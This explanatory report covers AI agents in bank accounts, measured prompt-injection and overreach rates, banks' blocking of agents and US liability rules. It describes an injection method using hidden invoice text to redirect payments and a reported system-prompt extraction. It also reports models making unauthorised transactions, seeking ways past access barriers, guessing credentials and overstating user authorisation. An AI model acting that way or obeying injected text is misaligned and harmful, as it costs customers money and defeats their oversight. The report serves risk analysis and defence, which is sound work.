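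The aggregators and app companies replied that they knew of no special targeting. Steve Boms, who ran a trade group that included aggregators, added that they sometimes helped by spotting criminals testing stolen logins and warning the banks. At least one aggregator made customers use a second proof of identity when their bank did not require it. Richard Parry, a former risk executive at JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Visa, accused aggregators of a "total failure" to protect data from breaches. But he was counting Facebook and the credit bureaus as aggregators, along with Plaid and Yodlee, so his accusation is weak evidence about companies that stored bank passwords.

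Nobody in that dispute named a case of thieves emptying bank accounts with passwords taken from an aggregator. The objection therefore has force, because companies can store bank passwords on a large scale for years without a publicly documented disaster.

The evidence from aggregators is less reassuring about AI agents, because safeguarding bank data was central to the aggregators' business, whereas almost anyone can release an AI assistant. OpenClaw's developers acknowledged that they could not review all the skills that strangers were submitting.

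## How often are agents tricked, or do more than they were asked?

An AI agent can lose a customer's money in two ways even if nobody has stolen the password. In prompt injection, someone plants text that the agent reads and follows instead of its user. Overreach is when an agent misreads its instructions or does more than they allow, without any attacker involved. Developers and outside researchers measured both during 2026, mostly in artificial tasks. The newest models failed much less often than their predecessors, though how often they still fail depends heavily on how hard the testers try to make them fail.

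### Why an agent can mistake a web page for its user

A language model receives everything in one stream, usually starting with the developer's instructions, followed by the user's request and the contents of any pages and files the agent opens. Developers train the model to prioritize their instructions and the user's over text it comes across during a task. But the model learns this priority only through training, and it has no separate channel for instructions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never fully solve prompt injection inside the model, because current designs can't reliably tell data from instructions, according to the website SuperAlign. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never go away completely, The Decoder reported.

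Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice that arrived by email, but the invoice is a fake sent by a criminal. It has the right amount and date, plus a line of white text on a white background saying the plumber's bank details have changed. The customer wouldn't see the line, but the agent's software might pass it to the model with the rest of the invoice. If the model follows it, the agent enters the criminal's account number. The customer then sees a request to approve a payment to the plumber for the expected amount.

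People fall for false bank details too. According to OpenAI, the difference is that the attacker deceives the agent inside the browser instead of phishing the person using it. This also makes the crime easier to repeat. Anthropic points out in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 that the attacker needn't choose a victim, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes can affect every agent that summarises it.

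An agent that is deceived while logged in to a bank could send a payment or copy a statement to a stranger, whereas one without access to any accounts might only give its user a wrong answer. Anthropic counts every web page, advertisement and embedded document that the agent loads as a possible route for hostile text, so customers' agents can be misled elsewhere even if a bank secures its own pages perfectly. The bank's pages also contain text that other people wrote, such as the note attached to an incoming payment.

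### Results from public contests

AgentDojo, a 2024 test environment that includes banking tasks, was an early attempt to measure prompt injection. Developers have since replaced the models of that time, and much of the newer evidence comes from public red-team contests, in which people compete to make a system fail. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that one contest produced attack success rates near 100% across many models and situations.

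*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to trick 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in every 31 attempts. No model resisted every attempt, and success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include contestants' first tries, so a practised attacker would probably do better. The two contests also used different scenarios, so the fall in success rates from nearly 100% to a few per cent exaggerates the progress between them.

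The security company Gray Swan runs the later contest and had held five more rounds by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The contest's scenarios include unintended financial transactions, stolen or destroyed data, and compromised systems. Gray Swan also collects attacks that worked on several models into a fixed test. Developers publish their results on this test in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

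Anthropic's September card covers 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt per scenario and 1.0% of the time with 15. When the model controlled a computer screen, the nearest equivalent to operating a bank's website, the 15-attempt rate was 4.1%. On an almost identical set of attacks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a 15-attempt rate of 8.5% for Astra, the model behind the company's Dots agents. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a rate of 27.0%.

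Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison were between 24% and 53%, so a customer's choice of agent matters a lot. Each of these figures combines attempts to trigger payments with attempts to cause other kinds of harm, so none is a rate for fraudulent transfers alone.

The rates also go out of date quickly. The Decoder reported a 15-attempt rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic later added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its published results, and the same model's rate in the September card was 4.8%. Other changes to the test may explain some of the rise, but a score from a few months ago can make an agent look safer than it is.

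### Tests in a browser

Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 as a browser agent, building 110 environments in which the agent was certain to meet a planted attack. The attacker had ten attempts in each. With the product's safeguards off, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64%) worked, all in scenarios Anthropic judged to be low-severity. None worked with the strongest safeguards on.

In 21 of the 29 successes, a safety filter had passed the request to an older Claude model, which answered in place of Fable 5.1. A customer who chooses an agent because it uses the newest model may therefore sometimes get an older model's resistance to attacks.

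The zero is encouraging but doesn't rule out occasional successes. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, June 2026) similarly found that none of 140 multi-step browser attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Saban calculated that the true success rate could still be as high as 2.60%. At that rate, 140 straight failures would happen by chance about one time in 40. If we treat Anthropic's 110 environments as a random sample, the same method allows a true rate of up to 3.3% per environment.

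Saban also argues that many alarming figures are out of date. Recent papers report that attacks succeeded 42–98% of the time, but these figures come mostly from retired models and from the most vulnerable model in each paper. However, Saban found that the same two models failed up to 100% of the time when the hostile text was in a "skill" for a coding agent. Developers seem to have trained models hardest against attacks in web pages, and that training doesn't necessarily protect against attacks elsewhere. The result for skills matters more to OpenClaw's users, who were installing skills from strangers.

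### Attackers who revise their text

In Anthropic's browser test, the attackers wrote their text to trick an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused that text on newer models. A criminal who sees one attack fail can write another. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) measures how much it helps attackers to revise their injections. The researchers gave seven models 1,024 browser tasks, each with a ready-made injection, and then let an attacker adapt the text for up to 64 attempts per task. They counted a task as lost if any attempt worked. Depending on the task, the attacker wanted the agent either to give a false answer or to change something in the application, which is closer to making a payment. The table gives the share of tasks lost by five of the seven models.

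| Model | Original text | After revision, all tasks | After revision, tasks that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 performed about equally well against the original attack text, and Sonnet 5 did worse than all three. After the text was revised, Sonnet 5 was easily the best. Results on the original text were therefore a poor guide to which agent would withstand a persistent attacker.

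The gap between methods is just as large for a single model. In Anthropic's browser test, with safeguards off, attackers succeeded against Sonnet 5 at least once in two of 110 environments, or 1.8%. In *BrowseSafe++*, attackers succeeded against the same model in 30.66% of tasks. The tasks were different, but the main reason for the gap is probably that only the *BrowseSafe++* attackers could revise their attacks.

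Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did much better on tasks that involve changing something than they did overall, because they were tricked into harmful actions much less often than into false answers. A false answer can still cost a bank customer money, for example if the agent says an unpaid bill has been paid.

Anthropic objects that tests with many attempts give the attacker an unrealistic advantage, since a real criminal doesn't know exactly how the victim has set up the agent and may attract attention by trying repeatedly. This is a fair point about attempts on one victim, but a criminal can also sign up for the same agent, test attacks on it in private, and send out only one that works.

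Newer models may better resist attackers that have practised on the tasks. When Gray Swan trained an automated attacker directly on 14 tasks involving control of a computer screen, it succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 2,800 attempts. In coding tasks, a stronger version of the attacker succeeded at least once in 38 of 40 scenarios. Every success came through the older model that answers diverted requests. Fourteen screen tasks are too few to show how the model would handle the variety of pages a customer's agent opens.

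### Mistakes without an attacker

*Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026) describes a harmless example of overreach in programming. Willison asked Claude Fable 5 to look through some code for the cause of a stray scrollbar, then left the computer. A few minutes later, Claude was opening windows in Firefox and Safari to investigate, although Willison had not told it to use a browser. A programmer might welcome this initiative, but an agent that acted the same way in a bank account could move money out of savings, unasked, so that a bill payment goes through.

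The nearest thing to a test of that behaviour is in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had its models do jobs in realistic workplace applications, including email, web browsing and sales software. It deliberately made the jobs confusing, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but left a safe way to finish each one. The rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 6.8% for Astra. For both models this was the most common kind of mistake, ahead of leaking data or sending messages without permission.

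OpenAI designed these jobs to cause mistakes, so someone paying a routine bill would run a much smaller risk. The comparison between models is more useful than either rate. The rate of unauthorised transactions fell by about four-fifths in one model generation, which suggests that training can reduce overreach.

Another OpenAI test, relevant to banks that try to keep agents out, measured how often models looked for a way around a barrier they were meant to respect, such as an access-denied error. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI had switched off the outer safeguards that might have stopped the models. But The Straits Times saw much the same behaviour when Muse kept trying to reach OCBC's login page.

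Training can also accidentally cause overreach. Anthropic found that some of its artificial training exercises had rewarded Claude for guessing credentials, and that the habit had spread to other computer-use exercises. It removed the faulty exercises from later training.

Figures from ordinary work are far lower. Anthropic monitors its models' behaviour inside the company and found that Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. One errand can take many responses, so the rate per errand would be higher. Anthropic's staff also presumably use Claude more for programming than for paying bills. Neither developer's figures come from customers' bank accounts, so they don't show how often agents make unwanted payments in practice.

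### What the defences achieve

An agent that asks before it pays gives the customer a chance to catch payments triggered by injected instructions, as well as the agent's own mistakes. OpenAI repeated its workplace test with the confirmation policy that users get by default, which sets out when the model must stop for the user's approval. The rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra.

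The policy helped the more careless model most. It didn't bring either rate to zero, because it is a set of written instructions and the model still has to recognise that the next click needs approval. It also made no real difference to how often Astra leaked data, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. These rates don't cover what customers do when asked for approval. A customer might approve the false plumber's invoice because the name and amount are right.

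Anthropic's August guide went further and banned payments in Claude's Chrome extension. In November, 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026) reported that a hacker known as Pliny had extracted the hidden instructions given to Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to the leak, Claude must refuse to trade shares, transfer money or type real passwords, even if the user authorises it. A ban like this stops customers from approving a bad payment by mistake, but only if the model obeys it, and 凤凰网 reported no test of how reliably it does.

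A site block can be firmer, because ordinary software can block a bank's address even if the model tries to open it. But it protects only the listed sites. An agent that can't open the bank's website may still be able to spend money with a card saved on a shopping site.

Other defences try to separate text the agent can trust from text it can't. Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to isolate material from outside sources, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, which gave no measurement of how well the technique works. Anthropic uses what it calls probes to inspect incoming material for signs of an injected instruction before the model acts on it. Its strongest setting, auto mode, adds a second check that blocks dangerous actions. Together, the two checks stopped every attempt in the browser test.

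The probes are less effective alone. Against Gray Swan's stronger coding attacker, they reduced the success rate on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. They made no difference in the screen-control test, but there were only two successful attacks to prevent. VentureBeat reported that safeguards on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, lowered the success rate of a screen-control attack after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

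Developers also train models to resist injections. OpenAI generates injections for training with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. It reports that resistance to indirect attacks in its GPT-Red tests rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra, which means failures fell from about one in 27 to one in 476. But OpenAI trained Astra with the same general approach it used for the test, so Gray Swan's outside test is a better guide to how Astra would handle unfamiliar attacks.

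### From a failure rate to a number of payments

With the confirmation policy on, Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions was 4.3%. At that rate, if a bank's customers asked their agents to make one million payments in a year, 43,000 would be unauthorised. The real number would surely be far lower, because OpenAI chose confusing jobs for its test.

A more reasonable estimate needs some assumptions. Say that one payment in 100 is as confusing as OpenAI's jobs and that the agent fails on those at the measured rate, making one bad payment each time. Say too that it never fails on the other 99, and that neither the bank nor the customer stops any of the mistakes. The expected number is then:

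1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.043 = 430

With Sol's rate of 7.4%, the total would be 740 bad payments. The one-in-100 share is a guess, and the total changes in proportion to it, so a share of one in 1,000 would give 43 bad payments with Astra. The estimate also leaves out prompt injection, where the total would depend mainly on how many hostile messages criminals sent.

If one mistake makes another more likely, the expected total stays the same, but the risk to a particular customer changes. If mistakes were independent, someone with ten confusing payments would have a 36% chance of at least one mistake (1 − 0.957¹⁰). In practice, an agent that misreads a company's bill in March may well misread that company's bill again in April.

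VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 show this kind of clustering in attacks. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. If attempts were independent, that chance would have passed 99.9% within 40 attempts. Evidently, attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and never succeeded in others. If payment mistakes cluster in the same way, the 430 bad payments would fall on fewer than 430 customers, and some of them would have the same payment go wrong month after month.

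## What had other banks seen, and can they tell an agent from a customer?

By the end of October 2026, several large banks and brokerages had said they were blocking outside AI agents. But a bank can only block an agent it recognises, and unnamed sources told Axios that many banks couldn't tell whether an agent was acting on a customer's instructions.

### The Axios report

Axios published its investigation on 22 October, five days before TechCrunch reported on Bank of America's email. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, wrote that major US banks were finding third-party agents operating in customers' accounts. Customers had generally given the agents their logins, so the access was unauthorised only because the bank hadn't agreed to it. In other cases, agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

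Bank executives called the situation horrifying, but Mills didn't say how many agents the banks had found, what the independent ones had done, or whether anyone had lost money. Everyone who described the detections was anonymous. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) noted that Axios had named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo as responding to the problem, but had not said that each had confirmed an incident. It added that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. News agencies often say this about another outlet's scoop on the day it appears, so it isn't evidence that the report was wrong.

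Later coverage added little confirmation. The CBS News story of 23 October drew on the Axios report. By 2 November, MobileSyrup's *Canadian banks blocking AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) had stated that US banks had "reported unauthorized activity", which makes anonymous remarks sound like an official disclosure.

Morgan Stanley said on the record that it hadn't observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", while Mills's sources said the firm had begun blocking third-party agents. Both could be true, because Morgan Stanley may have blocked agents as a precaution, or it may not count an agent as rogue if a client willingly gave it a password.

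The claim that some agents acted on their own is the hardest to check. A bank sees which pages someone opens and which payments they make, but not the chat in which the customer told the agent what to do, so a transfer that looks bizarre may be what the customer wanted. Unless the customer complains or the agent's maker shares its records, the bank has to guess. The claim is still plausible, because OpenAI's models made unauthorised transactions in the company's own workplace tests.

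### How many agents were there?

The best public figures come from Charles Schwab. Chief executive Rick Wurster told a conference on 28 October that Schwab might see a particular agent try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). On a 15 October earnings call, he had mentioned a daily report on blocked agents and said the number was "not many".

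That is tiny for a brokerage with tens of millions of accounts. The number of customers involved may be smaller still, because one agent can try several times, as Muse did when OCBC blocked it. But Schwab can count only the attempts it recognises, and an agent that starts work after the client has logged in might not appear in a count of login attempts.

Wurster concluded that few clients were interested in giving agents their credentials. Schwab had a commercial reason to say so, since fear of Muse had sent its shares down more than 6% in one session. But Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) also said that a small portion of its clients used such tools. Both statements are more consistent with a problem that was just beginning than with the "nightmare" in the Axios report. Ordinary retail banks may have seen more agents than Schwab did, since people pay their bills from checking accounts.

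### Who restricted what

Most of the announcements came within about two weeks in October.

| Company | Date in 2026 | Position on outside agents |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October | Won't let them operate in customers' accounts |
| Bank of America | 14 October | Limits their access to deposits while it works out who is liable |
| Citigroup | October | Doesn't let them log in to customers' accounts |
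| Charles Schwab | 15 October | Blocks them from logging in for clients |
| Morgan Stanley | Reported 22 October | Has begun blocking them, according to unnamed sources |
| RBC and Bank of Montreal (BMO) | 28 October | Don't let them into online banking |
| Wells Fargo | 24 November | Reserves the right to block some of them |

The table simplifies JPMorgan's position. Chief executive Jamie Dimon said on the earnings call that the bank wouldn't let just any outside agent in, and added, "You don't want rogue agents." Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, understood this to cover both logging in and acting on accounts. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) emphasised moving money and paying bills. The difference matters to a customer whose agent only checks a balance. Chief financial officer Jeremy Barnum said more specifically that JPMorgan blocked *some*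 of the credential-sharing services that let agents move money. According to EconoTimes, the bank was also working on a safer way to give agents access.

In Canada, RBC said it had decided to block personal agents from everything behind its login, and that it knew some clients would be disappointed. BMO said it didn't permit agents to use its digital services or carry out transactions. That afternoon, BNN Bloomberg was still waiting for answers from CIBC, TD, National Bank and Scotiabank (*Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns*, 2026). By the next morning, Lagerquist (2026) reported in *BMO, CIBC, RBC, TD Bank block personal AI agents* that CIBC and TD were blocking them too. Some large Canadian banks were only taking first steps to limit agents, according to Global News' *AI agents banned by several of Canada’s biggest banks as fears grow* (2026).

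Wells Fargo has the least strict written terms of the banks in the table. In its summary of the new agreement, it assumes that some customers will use third-party AI tools. It says that those customers authorise the bank to share the information the tool needs, and that the bank may treat the tool's requests as the customer's own. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quoted stronger wording from the agreement, under which an agent's instructions count as the customer's own "without further verification". 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, reported that Citigroup revised its terms in mid-November so that whatever an agent does counts as the customer's act, and that PNC and Citizens had changed their terms too.

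Terms like these apply whether or not the bank recognises the agent. If the customer is responsible either way, the bank has less need to know whether the customer or the agent acted.

The brokerage Robinhood had taken the opposite approach in May, when it said customers could connect third-party agents that trade shares and make card purchases without asking for approval each time. By October, Schwab was testing a more cautious version. *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that traders could connect one AI model through a link whose login Schwab controlled, and that the model couldn't move clients' money. Schwab was therefore blocking agents that used passwords, not all AI.

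### How a bank recognises software

Banks were looking for automated logins long before AI agents existed, mainly because criminals use programs to try stolen passwords in bulk. A bank typically collects several clues during a visit and combines them into a risk score. The customer notices nothing unless the score is high enough that the bank asks for a one-time code, delays a payment or refuses the login.

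Some of the clues come from the device and the network. A browser reveals its version, language, time zone and screen size to the websites it visits, and the bank may have left a cookie that marks the device as familiar. The IP address usually shows roughly where the connection comes from, and whether it belongs to a home broadband company or a data centre. If a customer has always used the same laptop in Ohio, a login by a cloud agent such as Muse may look to the bank as if the customer has suddenly switched to an unknown machine in a data centre.

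How a visitor types and moves the mouse also gives clues. People type unevenly, correct mistakes, and move the pointer in wandering curves. Software may fill in a whole field at once or click a button without first moving the pointer to it. These clues aren't conclusive, because a password manager also fills in fields at once, and a blind person using a screen reader may never touch a mouse.

Finally, the bank can look at the order and speed of a visitor's actions. A scraper might open the same three pages in the same order every night. An AI agent is less regular, but it could pause before every click while it waits for the model's answer, even on pages where a customer wouldn't need to think.

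The order of actions also matters because each step can look acceptable when the whole sequence doesn't. Changing a phone number, adding a payee and emptying a savings account are each normal, but someone who does all three in five minutes may well be a thief. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, made a similar point about companies that use agents for their own payments. He wants auditors to test the whole path an agent takes, including unexpected paths, as well as the individual approvals (Daly, 2026, *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*).

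These clues help a bank decide whether software is operating the account, but are much less useful for deciding whether the customer wanted it to. One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell agents apart and to tell whether an agent had the user's permission.

### An agent in the customer's own browser

Claude in Chrome and Gemini in Chrome are harder to recognise than a cloud agent because they work on the customer's own computer. The bank sees a familiar device, the usual home connection and its own cookie. If the customer logs in before asking the agent for help, checks at the login page find nothing wrong, because the customer did the typing and the agent had not yet acted.

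That leaves the agent's behaviour after login, which is weaker evidence because a visit may last only a minute or two and the customer and the agent can take turns. A customer might log in, let the agent fill in a payment, correct the amount by hand and then submit it. It isn't obvious whether the bank should count that payment as the agent's or the customer's.

Blocks on outside agents therefore probably work best against cloud agents, which come from recognisable networks.

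### Locked-out customers and disguised thieves

A bank that blocks anything resembling an agent will also block some real customers, and because agents are rare, even a good detector can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a bank has 10 million logins a day and that one in 1,000 comes from an agent. Suppose also that its detector catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 0.5% of people. These numbers are invented, but they show the difficulty:

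Agents flagged: 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500

People flagged: 9,990,000 × 0.005 = 49,950

About 84% of the flagged logins would be from people. If the bank made the detector stricter about what it flags, so that it was wrong about only one person in 10,000, it would flag 999 people a day, but it would almost certainly miss more agents. The bank needs better clues to reduce both kinds of error, because changing the threshold reduces one and increases the other.

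The harm from a false alarm depends on what the bank does next. Asking for a one-time code delays the customer by a few seconds, but freezing online access may leave someone unable to pay the rent until they have spent an hour on the phone. People who use assistive software, travel often or share a computer are probably more likely than others to trigger a false alarm.

A customer who does use an agent can be locked out for a different reason. A correct password arriving from an unfamiliar computer in a data centre is what a bank would expect to see after a theft, so freezing the account is sensible even though nobody has stolen anything. Wurster's weekly figures count logins that Schwab blocked, so they don't show how many clients lost access to their accounts as a result. Mills reported that banks were planning for the "day after" a serious incident, so that they could quickly secure accounts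 or restore customers' access.

The bank can also make the opposite mistake and take a thief's login for a customer's agent. If it stops treating logins from data centres as suspicious because customers' agents use them, it loses one of its better ways to spot a stolen password. Blocking all agents avoids this problem, which is a good security argument for a complete ban, even if most agents are harmless.

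Call centres face a similar difficulty. Staff often check a caller's identity with questions about the account, but an AI agent or a thief who has logged in could answer many of them. Employees who learn to accept AI assistants speaking for customers will find it harder to refuse a criminal who claims to be such an assistant.

### Agents that identify themselves

Instead of guessing, a bank could require agents to prove what they are, for example with a digital signature. The agent's maker keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key, and the website receiving it checks the signature with the public key. Without Muse's secret key, another program can't produce Muse's signature, even if it identifies itself as Muse.

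A signature of this kind shows which company's agent is connecting, but not whether the customer sent it. If a thief opens an account with the same company and gives its agent a stolen password, the agent's signature is still valid.

Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for proving identity online, told Daly that people could keep signed digital versions of documents such as a driving licence or passport. An agent could then show the bank that a verified person had authorised it to do certain things within certain limits, and the bank could check and record this. The alliance is working on such credentials with the International Organization for Standardization, the OpenID Foundation and the World Wide Web Consortium.

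Suppose a customer signs a permission on their phone that lets an agent pay one electricity company up to $150 a month from one checking account. The agent presents the permission with each payment, and the bank checks the customer's signature, the payee and the amount. A thief who has only the password can't create the permission. If hidden text tricks the agent into trying to pay someone else, the bank rejects the payment because the payee doesn't match. But if the agent misreads a bill for $104 as $140, the payment goes through because it is within the limit.

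Some tools for identifying agents and recording what they may do already exist. OpenAI's retired ChatGPT agent signed its requests to websites. In autumn 2025, Visa announced a scheme that lets shops recognise approved shopping agents by their signatures, and Google announced one in which customers sign a record of what an agent may buy. Both schemes were designed for shopping, where sellers want the agents' business, while banks in October 2026 mostly wanted to keep agents out.

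The national systems Daly listed identify people, not agents, though agents' permissions could be based on them. Sweden and Norway have BankID, and Singapore has Singpass. EU countries must offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and banks there must accept it by 2027, but the European Commission doubts that every country will be ready. The US government has left the matter to the states. Arizona, California, Colorado, Georgia, Maryland and Utah offer driving licences on a phone, but Shikiar said most people don't know what to do with them. A US bank that wanted to check an agent's permission against a verified identity would therefore have to exclude many customers or build its own system.

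Shikiar thought banks were right to limit or block agents until such credentials exist. The FIDO Alliance has an interest in that view because it writes the standards, but the argument is sound, if incomplete. A harder problem is that agents don't have to identify themselves. While banks are blocking agents, one that identifies itself is the easiest to turn away, so its maker gains little from signing. An open-source assistant such as OpenClaw may have no company to vouch for what it does. Signatures would let a bank admit the agents it trusts, but it would still have to work out whether each unsigned visitor was a person.

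## Who bears the loss when an agent moves money?

Under US law, a customer who gives an AI agent a bank login will probably bear the loss if the agent makes a mistake. But if a thief steals the login from the agent's maker, the bank usually has to refund most or all of the money. In its email, Bank of America held customers responsible for activity resulting from shared access, without distinguishing mistakes from theft. The law is least clear when a criminal tricks the agent into paying. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) called the legal protections for people who hand tasks and purchases to AI "murky".

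### What Regulation E covers

Regulation E, the federal rule that implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers. It covers most payments a customer makes from a personal account online or with a debit card.

Under the federal regulations published on eCFR, the government's online collection, a transfer is an "unauthorized electronic fund transfer" if someone other than the consumer initiated it without "actual authority" and the consumer received no benefit from it. Actual authority means permission that the consumer really gave. If a consumer believes a swindler's story and personally sends the money, the transfer doesn't meet this definition, because nobody else initiated it.

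A transfer also doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer "furnished" the access device to the person who made it. The CFPB defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access that a consumer can use to start a transfer, which fits an online banking password. The Act itself, as reproduced by the legal website Justia, contains the same exclusion, so the CFPB couldn't abolish it just by rewriting the regulation.

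The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, applies the exclusion to a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the customer allowed. If a customer lends a brother a debit card to withdraw $100 and he withdraws $500, the customer is "fully liable" for all $500.

The customer can end the exclusion by telling the bank that the brother's transfers are no longer authorised, but this works only if the customer withdraws permission completely. Telling an agent never to spend more than $150 is a useful limit, but it doesn't create a new duty for the bank to refund a $200 payment.

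The rule makes sense for a brother, because the customer chose him and knows how reliable he is, while the bank can't tell what he was asked to do. It makes less sense for an AI agent, because most customers can't judge how often it makes mistakes, while the company that trained it can.

### How much a customer can lose

The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* bases a customer's maximum loss from an unauthorised transfer on how quickly the customer reports the problem.

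| When the customer tells the bank | The most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the card or login was lost or stolen | $50 |
| After those two business days | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the theft | The amounts above, plus everything taken after the 60 days and before the report |

These amounts are maximums. In an example from Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a thief takes $35 and the customer, who reports it in time, loses at most $35.

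Under the $500 limit, the customer owes up to $50 of what the thief took before the two business days ran out, plus whatever the thief took between then and the report, up to a total of $500. The amount owed therefore depends on the order of the thefts. In an example from the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, a thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and the deadline is Wednesday at midnight. The customer reports the theft on Friday and owes $500. If the thief had taken the $600 first and the $100 second, the customer would have owed $150.

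The customer owes for the later thefts only if the bank also shows that a prompt report would have prevented them. The bank must allow extra time if something like a hospital stay or a long trip delayed the report.

A customer's carelessness doesn't raise any of these limits, even if, in the CFPB's example, they wrote their PIN on their debit card. A bank therefore can't refuse to refund a theft on the grounds that giving the password to an AI company was careless. To refuse, it has to argue that the transfer wasn't unauthorised.

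### What Bank of America's contract says about agents

The bank's online banking agreement of 19 October covers errors and unauthorised transactions in sections 8.A and 8.B, and passwords for small business accounts in section 9.A. In these clauses, Bank of America refers throughout to people and doesn't mention AI agents.

Under section 8.B, a customer who lets "another person" use the ID, password and related codes is responsible for everything that person does, "even if he or she exceeds your authorization". The customer remains responsible until they notify the bank that the person is no longer authorised, so that the bank can block the login and issue a new one. The clause closely follows the CFPB's comment about family members.

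The contract is a better guide than the email to what a customer would owe, because the email described the customer's responsibility more broadly. Under the contract, customers are responsible only for the person they permitted, not for a thief who stole the login from an agent's maker. They can also end that responsibility by notifying the bank, which the email did not mention.

The contract limits customers' liability for theft more than Regulation E does. Customers owe nothing for unauthorised transactions if they notify the bank within 60 days after it sends the statement showing them, even where Regulation E would let the bank hold them liable for up to $50 or $500. Under Regulation E, if a contract or state law sets a lower liability than the federal limits, the lower one applies.

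The same agreement has detailed terms for Erica, the bank's own assistant. The bank warns that Erica may misunderstand a request, and makes customers responsible for checking what Erica displays. It treats a transaction made through Erica as authorised even if someone else's voice started it. So the bank also asks customers to accept some of the risk of Erica's mistakes, although Erica chooses from a fixed set of answers and doesn't use a large language model.

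A customer would still have a better claim over a mistake by Erica than over one by an outside agent. Banks must correct "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones, according to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*. If Erica misheard a payee's name, the customer could argue that the bank had got the instruction wrong. If an outside agent entered the wrong payee, the bank would have carried out the instruction it received.

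### Why a contract can't reduce the federal protection

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act prohibits any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it. The CFPB tells banks that a contract can't restrict those rights, and that trying to do so breaks the law. The email can't restrict them either, so Keverenge was right about it.

This also limits the new terms at other banks. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) summarized Wells Fargo's change as making customers responsible for what their agents do with their money. For an agent's own mistakes, such a term mostly restates the rule about the brother. If the bank used it to refuse a refund after a thief had taken over the agent, the term would probably be unenforceable.

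Citigroup's terms could raise this problem directly. According to the headline of the Korean report on them, the customer is responsible even if someone hacks the agent. If Citigroup applied its terms that way to a personal account, the customer could argue that they never gave the hacker the login.

### The agent pays the wrong payee

Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay $2,000 to a builder, but the agent pays another saved payee with a similar name. Nobody has stolen or hacked anything. The customer will almost certainly bear the $2,000 loss.

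The transfer does not count as unauthorised under either of two views the bank can take. The bank can treat the agent's maker as someone who got the password from the customer and then exceeded the customer's instructions. Or it can treat the agent as a tool, in which case the customer initiated the transfer, much as someone who sets up a standing payment initiates each instalment.

To win, the customer would have to show that someone else initiated the payment and that the customer had never given them the login. That is difficult if the customer typed the password into the agent's sign-in form. It might be easier if the customer logged in personally and let the agent work in the open browser tab, because the customer never gave anyone the password. The bank could answer that an open session is itself a "means of access". The CFPB's comments don't cover that situation.

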